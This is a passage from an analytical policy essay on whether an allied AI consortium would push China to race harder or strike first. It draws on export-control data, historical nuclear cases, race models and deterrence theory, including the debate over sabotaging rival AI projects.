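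The argument that the controls built a protected market is based on sales. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed, and Deng expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate the country's AI servers (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, 2026). Huawei is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

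These customers may give Huawei useful feedback as well as revenue. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading laboratories have spent years reporting its faults. Epoch thinks Chinese laboratories could now do the same for Huawei, which would help it design better chips. This has only begun, but there are signs of progress, such as the delivery company Meituan saying it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, by techbuzzchina, examines that claim.

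Both arguments can be right, because they mostly concern different controls. The ban on selling Nvidia's chips gave Huawei its customers, while the bans on equipment and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. If Washington allowed chip sales but kept the other bans, Chinese laboratories would get more compute immediately and Huawei might lose orders.

Huawei might not lose many, however. IFP, an American policy institute, argues that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips regardless, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. Recent events support this. When Washington lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. Shipments of the more powerful H200 later stalled while Beijing promoted domestic hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). But perhaps Beijing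 turned American chips away because it had learned from earlier bans not to depend on them, and the trade figures would look the same in either case.

Timing poses a similar problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls of October 2022, and AI spending rose worldwide, so some of what looks like China's response to the controls is its response to ChatGPT. The controls have also tightened in stages, and the memory stockpile softened the latest stage until this year, so their full effect may be only beginning. Chatham House wrote in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that controls alone would largely fail to slow China, because AI no longer depends so heavily on hardware. That may prove true, but the chip and memory figures suggest otherwise for the next few years.

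On balance, the export controls have probably slowed China. The evidence doesn't show by how much, but if they cut its speed by 30%, extra effort would have had to raise that reduced speed by 43% to make up the loss. Most of the extra effort has gone into factories that cannot yet make enough good chips.

### The bomb and the space station

China has been shut out of important technologies before. In January 1955, when the Soviet Union was an ally, Mao decided to build nuclear weapons. The Soviets trained Chinese scientists, helped build a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and promised in October 1957 to supply a sample bomb. In June 1959 they told China they would not send the bomb, and in the summer of 1960 they withdrew their experts.

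The Chinese named their bomb project 596 after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. In 1961, during a famine, some leaders wanted to slow the project to save money. The government continued it, and in late 1962 put Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, in charge of a commission that could demand help from any ministry. China tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later.

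Exclusion clearly increased China's effort, but it may have delayed the first test, since a sample bomb and experienced advisers would have saved work. Britain took less than six years from its decision to its first test, while China, a much poorer country, took almost ten. The Soviet Union also cut off its help too late to stop the project. The uranium for the first Chinese bomb came from the plant at Lanzhou. The consortium's founders would face the same difficulty if they admitted China and then expelled it.

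China's space station is a weaker example of a response to exclusion. In September 1992, six years before the first piece of the International Space Station went into orbit, China approved a plan for crewed spaceflight that was to end with a station of its own. A Chinese minister said in 2007 that China would like to join the international station, but the partners never admitted it. In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from working with China without special permission. China launched the core of its station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and added the third and last main module in October 2022.

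By then the project had taken China 30 years, and its station had about a fifth of the mass of the international one. Exclusion removed the option of joining the international station, though it wasn't what gave China the idea of building its own. Europe and Japan joined and never built their own. China might have done the same if it had been a partner, although its record in ITER, where it kept up its own fusion programme, suggests otherwise.

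Neither case was a race that the first to finish could win outright. A bomb in 1964 protected China about as well as one in 1960 would have, and China lost nothing by coming second with Tiangong. If AI gives the leader a decisive advantage, a delay of a few years could matter much more.

### Trading safety for speed

A rival that cannot get more chips can still go faster by taking more risks. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

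Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner that takes every precaution (s = 1) is certain to avoid one.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

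Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can always cut safety to try to overtake. It has no reason to do so if losing to a safe leader is worth at least as much as winning less safely, or (1 − e) × the leader's safety ≥ its own safety. The leader can stay in front only if its safety exceeds the follower's by no more than Δ. Together these conditions give the leader's safety level:

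s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The race becomes more dangerous as the leader's advantage shrinks and as enmity between the teams grows. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. The danger is greatest when risk-taking matters more than skill.

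Surprisingly, disaster is more likely when the teams know each other's capabilities. If two bitter enemies have capabilities somewhere between 0 and 1 and neither knows even its own, the equations give a 50% chance of disaster. If each knows both capabilities, the average chance rises to 67%, because teams that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. Inspections could therefore raise the risk, because each side would learn how close the other is.

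The model leaves out a good deal. Its teams agree about the danger and cannot stop, share their work, steal from each other or attack each other. Most importantly for denial, each team's capability is fixed, so a team can't respond to an embargo by investing more. Withholding chips from the follower would only widen the lead, which in the model always helps unless it also raises enmity.

### Would a joint allied project provoke more effort?

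The consortium might widen the founders' lead but also increase China's enmity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States now has a lead of 0.2 and China's enmity is 0.5, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. If a joint project doubled the lead to 0.4 and enmity stayed the same, the chance would fall to 20%. But if China concluded that a victory for the founders would end its independence, and its enmity doubled to 1, the chance would return to 60%. In this model, a larger lead doesn't reduce the risk if the rival's enmity rises in the same proportion.

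China can tolerate American companies being ahead because they compete with each other and sell to much of the world. An alliance of governments that announced a plan to reach superintelligence first and stop everyone else's frontier training would be much more threatening, even if it withheld no more chips than today's export controls do. A joint project would therefore probably make China race harder than the controls have. Sharing benefits and offering credible guarantees could reduce this effect, because China would lose less if the founders won.

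It is less clear what China could do with its extra determination. It has plenty of room to spend more, since ten times its private AI investment in 2025 would still be less than half of America's. But spending more can't quickly get it chips that its factories are unable to make. Extra spending would achieve even less if the consortium also led the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment and memory.

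Pooling existing chips would work faster. China's chips are divided among several competing companies, and the government could order them to combine. If five laboratories had equal shares, a merged project would have five times the compute of any one of them without new chips. It wouldn't go five times as fast, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute and the laboratories would no longer compete. Still, pooling could plausibly provide the 43% needed to cancel a moderate cut, and an allied project would give Beijing an obvious reason to do it.

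China could also put more resources into smuggling and theft. Both would become more rewarding if the founders gathered their best work at one site, though security there would presumably be better than at today's companies. The founders could make distillation harder by keeping their strongest models private. That would remove an input that chip controls have not restricted, and might slow China more than another round of chip restrictions. But it would conflict with Forethought's offer of model access to countries in good standing, one of the incentives meant to keep China from racing.

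## Might an excluded power strike first?

A rival can spend more, smuggle more and take more risks, and still see that it will lose. It then has to accept losing or use force while it still can. China could launch a preventive strike even if it didn't expect the founders to attack.

### Why a losing side might fight

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree on who would win should be able to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why they sometimes can't. One of his answers is that a rising state may offer a fair deal today, but nobody can hold it to that deal once it is stronger. The declining state may attack because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it understands its rival perfectly and knows that both would rather avoid a war. For Beijing, that peace might put Taiwan permanently out of reach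 and make the Communist Party's survival depend on the founders' goodwill.

An example shows when a government would gain by fighting. Suppose it values each year at 0.95 of the year before. This year is then worth 0.05 of the whole future, and all later years together are worth 0.95. If the government went to war today, it would win with probability 0.4 and lose 0.2 of the value of everything in dispute through the fighting itself. If it waits, it expects to get nothing from next year on.

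- Fighting now gives it 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.20.
- Waiting gives it 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05.

The second figure is generous, because it assumes that the rising state hands over everything in dispute this year to buy peace. Fighting is still four times as good. Three changes would each remove the motive:

| Change | Value of fighting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The declining state has a guaranteed later share of 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
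| War costs 0.36 instead of 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Its odds of winning fall by only 0.04 a year | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the state could still fight next year and get 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.16, so it loses nothing by waiting a year. The same is true the year after. A slow decline therefore gives the two sides time to keep adjusting their bargain, while an intelligence explosion might not.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this into a general rule. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of what they are fighting over, and both care a lot about the future, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d ÷ (1 − d). If war would destroy a tenth of the stake, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If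 it would destroy a third, the fall has to exceed 50 points, and if it would destroy half, no fall is big enough.

Powell's rule implies that countries with large nuclear arsenals should never fight a preventive war, but it assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today, so even a much stronger rival would concede something to avoid it. If superintelligence let the founders disarm China while suffering almost no damage themselves, they would not need to concede anything, and China would be right to expect no concessions.

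A lot therefore depends on whether nuclear deterrence would survive. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Fearon as a sceptic, who argued in 2025 that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Contributors to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considered whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons in more hands. If China's deterrent survived, it would work much like the guaranteed share in the example, but only if Chinese leaders believed in advance that it would survive.

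### Acting on a suspicion

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, fast shifts in power come from military programmes that governments choose to start. If everyone could see these programmes, the threat of preventive war would deter governments from starting them, and there would be peace. A government that can hide its programme may be tempted to keep it secret until it is too late to stop. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. The paper illustrates the argument with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the United States found no active weapons programme.

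In the worked example, suppose the declining state will either lose everything or keep a share of 0.4, and isn't sure which. If fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.2, it attacks only if it thinks the chance of losing everything is above 61%. If fighting would reduce its payoff by only 0.1, the threshold falls to 34%, so a government that expects less harm from attacking will attack on weaker evidence.

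Uncertainty can also keep a government from striking. *Peaceful Uncertainty* modelled states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and found that the standard models predict too much war. These states don't know how far power will shift, whereas Debs and Monteiro's attacker suspects a hidden programme.

AI involves both. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, notes that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs or what its models can do. Outsiders will know even less if developers keep their best models for internal use. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would bring dominance, though the essay puts the chance above 50% for a country that develops it alone.

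### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects instead of going to war, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expect each side to hold back because every large project is vulnerable. Their prediction holds only if superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, a rival would rather risk war than be dominated, and the leading state would rather slow down than fight.

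In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would behave this way. Their first objection is that AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that handing AI research over to a large fleet of AIs that design their successors without people would obviously justify one. They add that deterrence can work with vague limits. American generals have said that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested that limit.

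That threshold may come too late. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, argues that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years, and that inspections could support earlier limits if those projections are wrong. But a faster process would give a rival more reason to act before it begins, when the evidence is weakest.

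Poor visibility makes this worse. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states can't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to be stable. A government might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but say it comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their scheme. They also think visibility is fairly good for now, because most laboratories have lax security and spies are already motivated. A consortium with strong security would be harder to spy on, so that reassurance would no longer hold.

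Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild, or move its training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. An attacker might need only a delay, but a few months would not help China much unless it had a plan for using them.

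The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might well prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat would be empty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better defences could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of missile attack as a deterrent, which would be dangerously unstable.

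Hendrycks and Khoja would manage this risk with a ladder of responses known in advance, so that a small act of sabotage warns the rival before anyone considers a large one. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because their scheme works by stopping a project. It needs neither the ability to strike back after being attacked nor proof of who was responsible. That answers part of the criticism, but a victim may still retaliate on suspicion, and an attacker that hides its identity can't use the attack to send a clear warning.

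Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argue that a state facing the threat may as well carry on with its project, since giving in means losing it and defiance at worst leads to the same result. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still slow the racing state by forcing it to spend heavily on defence, and would push it towards less alarming methods.

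A rival may prefer theft to a strike. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the scheme counted stealing model weights as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft can also stay secret, and it gives the thief a working model. As long as China thinks it can steal what the founders build, it has much less reason to bomb the project.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and RAND's Burdette and Demelash at the low end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons for doubt: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing.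 But it adds that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take a similar risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratory.

### What a consortium changes

Forethought recognises that a consortium would be harder to defeat than the United States alone, but would also give outsiders more reason to attack. The worked example can include both effects. The numbers below are invented, and are based on the assumptions that a consortium would lower China's chance of winning a war and make the war more damaging to it, and that China would keep some influence if American companies or the American government were ahead instead of a consortium.

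| Project | Odds of winning today | Cost of war | Later share | Value of fighting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Consortium that leaves outsiders nothing | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Consortium that guarantees a small share | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

China waits in the first case but attacks in the second, although the consortium is the stronger opponent. In the third case, China waits again. Against a consortium this strong, a guaranteed share of just over 0.05 would be enough to keep China from attacking, compared with 0.16 in the original example. Greater force therefore reduces the share the founders must guarantee, but they still have to guarantee one.

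Spreading data centres among the founders also has mixed effects. An attacker would have to hit several countries to stop the work, and would probably end up fighting all of them. All of America's eight partners except New Zealand have working mutual defence treaties with it. But a data centre in Japan or South Korea is much closer to China than one in Texas, and an attacker might hope that the United States would hesitate to start a nuclear war over a building abroad. Each extra host's own disputes could also draw the project into a conflict.

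Pooling the work also creates a single target for sabotage. Several American companies now train frontier models separately, so a saboteur who stopped one would barely slow the others. The consortium would replace them with one programme and forbid comparable training elsewhere. A serious breach of its network could set back all frontier development, unless the founders kept independent teams and copies of the work.

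The last difference is that a rival would see a consortium's plans more clearly than those of companies, which can gain a lead gradually without anyone declaring an intention to dominate. A founding treaty would have a signing date, a list of members and a ban on outside training, and probably months of public debate before ratification. Chinese planners would know that they were excluded and roughly how long they had to act. But they would also know what the project was for, which they would not know about a secret American programme.

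### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan is the one place where China could do great damage to the founders' AI without attacking a founder. A blockade could cut off most of their advanced chips even if it left the factories intact.

The founders would quickly feel the loss of Taiwan's chip output. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing at its recent rate, about 70% of the compute in use a year from now would come from chips not yet made. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, but its plants there could replace only a small part of Taiwan's output.

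China would gain less from an attack on the chip supply than this suggests, because the chips already in data centres would keep running. By Stanford HAI's count, the United States had over ten million more H100-equivalents than China before this year's production. Huawei would need about 12 years to make that many at its 2026 rate. It expects to speed up, but a war would threaten its supplies of foreign parts and materials. If the founders already had enough compute to reach AGI, closing the factories would not stop them. An attack therefore makes more sense early in a race than late.

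Capturing the factories would be harder than closing them. They depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of skilled engineers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable. China would also lose its smuggled Nvidia chips and a major supplier of ordinary chips for its electronics industry. It would face sanctions and quite possibly a war with the United States.

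China claimed Taiwan long before AI chips mattered, so AI would add to an existing motive, perhaps mainly through Fearon's logic. If Beijing believed that the founders would soon be strong enough to protect Taiwan permanently, it could conclude that force would work only if used now. Growth in American chipmaking would reduce what China gains by closing Taiwan's factories, but it would also give Washington less reason to defend them, and Beijing might recognize this.

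Forethought proposes leaving Taiwan out of the founding group. The founders would then depend on factories in Taiwan, which would have no seat in the project and has no formal defence treaty with any of them. This may be less provocative than making Taiwan a member, but it would leave the project's most important supplier more exposed than any other.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes

For 80 years, governments have faced a similar choice about whether to attack a rival's nuclear weapons program, and they have usually decided not to. The closest parallel is the American debate over attacking China's program, because a leading power was watching a hostile one approach a decisive technology.

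President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese programme, possibly by force. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study the following spring concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided to let the test happen rather than strike unprovoked. They approached the Soviets again, this time through the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its first bomb a month later.

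American intelligence had also misread China's nuclear programme. Analysts expected the first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack on the plants that worried them most might not have prevented the test.

The Soviet Union considered the same step five years later, after its troops and China's fought on their border in March 1969. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration did not encourage the idea, and a senior official said publicly that a wider war would deeply concern the United States. China already had a few nuclear weapons and an enormous army. The Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began in October. If Moscow was only threatening an attack to force negotiations, the threat helped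 to produce them, but historians still disagree about whether it was planning to carry one out.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought Iraq would use it to make nuclear bombs, and diplomacy had not stopped France from supplying it. An attack after the reactor started up could have spread radioactive material over the city. Begin also faced an election that month and feared that his opponents would not act if they won. Iraq was fighting Iran and couldn't easily retaliate.

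The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, and Washington briefly delayed deliveries of fighter aircraft. The raid destroyed Iraq's reactor and may have delayed its nuclear programme, but it also made Iraq, whose commitment had been uncertain, determined to continue. Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium, which ended only with its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

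| Case | Decision | Main reasons | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–50 | Officials discussed preventive war; Truman rejected it | Moral objections, and doubt that bombing would bring victory | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Prepared a strike, then held back | Fear of a war that would devastate Seoul; a chance of talks | A freeze that year, and a first nuclear test in 2006 |
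| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Destroyed a nearly finished reactor | A single known target, and hope that silence would prevent a war | Syria did not retaliate |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | Bombed enrichment sites | Iran's stock of enriched uranium, and its weakened defences | Iran retaliated, and was at war with the United States again by March 2026 |

None of these governments bombed the programme of a state that already had nuclear weapons. The attackers chose weaker opponents with a few known sites. A consortium's founders would include two nuclear powers, the United States and Britain, and would have data centres on several continents. Judging by this record, China would probably not attack them openly.

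Sabotage has been easier to attempt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes and Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear work. The best-known of the cyberattacks, which became public in 2010, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and did not start a war. A rival could reasonably hope for a similar reaction to a covert attack on an AI project.

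The nuclear cases may mislead about the danger of waiting. US officials in 1964 could accept a Chinese bomb because American forces would still deter China after the test. If superintelligence ended deterrence, waiting would be far more dangerous than it was then. But data centres do ordinary commercial work, so an attack on one would be harder to justify to the world than an attack on a secret reactor.

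### Measures that might lower the risk

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival. Spending money to prove good intentions would not work, because an aggressive government would gladly spend as much. It has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful one does, since it wants to reach dominance undisturbed. A public pledge is somewhat better because breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but a dominant power might no longer care. The leaders could also change, or change their minds once they had the power.

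Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the written rules that developers train their AI to follow. A consortium could require six of its nine founders to agree before changing such a rule, which would make it harder for one government to remove. But developers still can't guarantee that an AI will obey its rules, and outsiders would struggle to check that there was no second AI without such a rule. Even an obedient AI might invent something that looked harmless but that people later turned into a weapon.

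The promise may not have to be very strong. A rival attacks only if it believes that AI can bring dominance, that the founders are on course to achieve it, and that they would abuse it. If China were 80% sure of each, taking the earlier ones as given, it would put the chance of all three at 51%, below the 61% needed for an attack in the earlier example. Making China modestly less sure of any one of them could therefore matter. If China expected to catch up eventually, the promise would only have to last until then.

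Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European governments did this in earlier centuries, when a country that gained territory agreed to compensate its rivals. Giving an excluded rival a real share of power, in the form of chips, a protected stake or votes, might serve the same purpose here. The share is more convincing if the founders can't take it back, but giving it conflicts with the consortium's aim of a wide lead.

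In the worked example, spreading the same loss of power over ten years removed the excluded power's motive to strike first. The founders could slow down by announcing limits on how fast they would scale up and pausing at agreed points. There is no historical test of this for AI, and a rival would need some way to confirm that a pause was real.

Debs and Monteiro's theory supports more openness through inspections, because a government that can see its rival's programme doesn't have to act on suspicion. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also argues that openness should help on balance, but that it could backfire if a country learned that its rival was further ahead than it had thought. Openness is therefore safest early on, before either side has much to be alarmed about. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September is a small step towards it.

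Stronger defences would make an attack less likely to work, and so less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts resilience first. But if the founders announced that their data centres would be invulnerable in two years, a rival would have a reason to strike before then. Quiet, gradual improvements to network security carry less of that risk than a crash programme to build underground sites.

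**Agreed rules on force.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty that explicitly gives its members the right to use force, which similar treaties usually leave unsaid. The paper argues that stating this right strengthens deterrence and makes abuse harder, since the treaty can define when force is allowed and require it to stop once the threat is gone. Those members would be bound by the ban they enforced, but a consortium that claimed a right to bomb others for building frontier AI while building it itself would give China one more reason to fear it.

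In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the installations' locations every January since 1992, even in years when their armies were close to war. Neither has attacked a listed site, though both might have held back anyway for fear of retaliation. The founders and China could make a similar agreement about data centres without settling who may join the consortium. Each would have to give the other a list of targets, but most of the large ones have already been found in satellite images.
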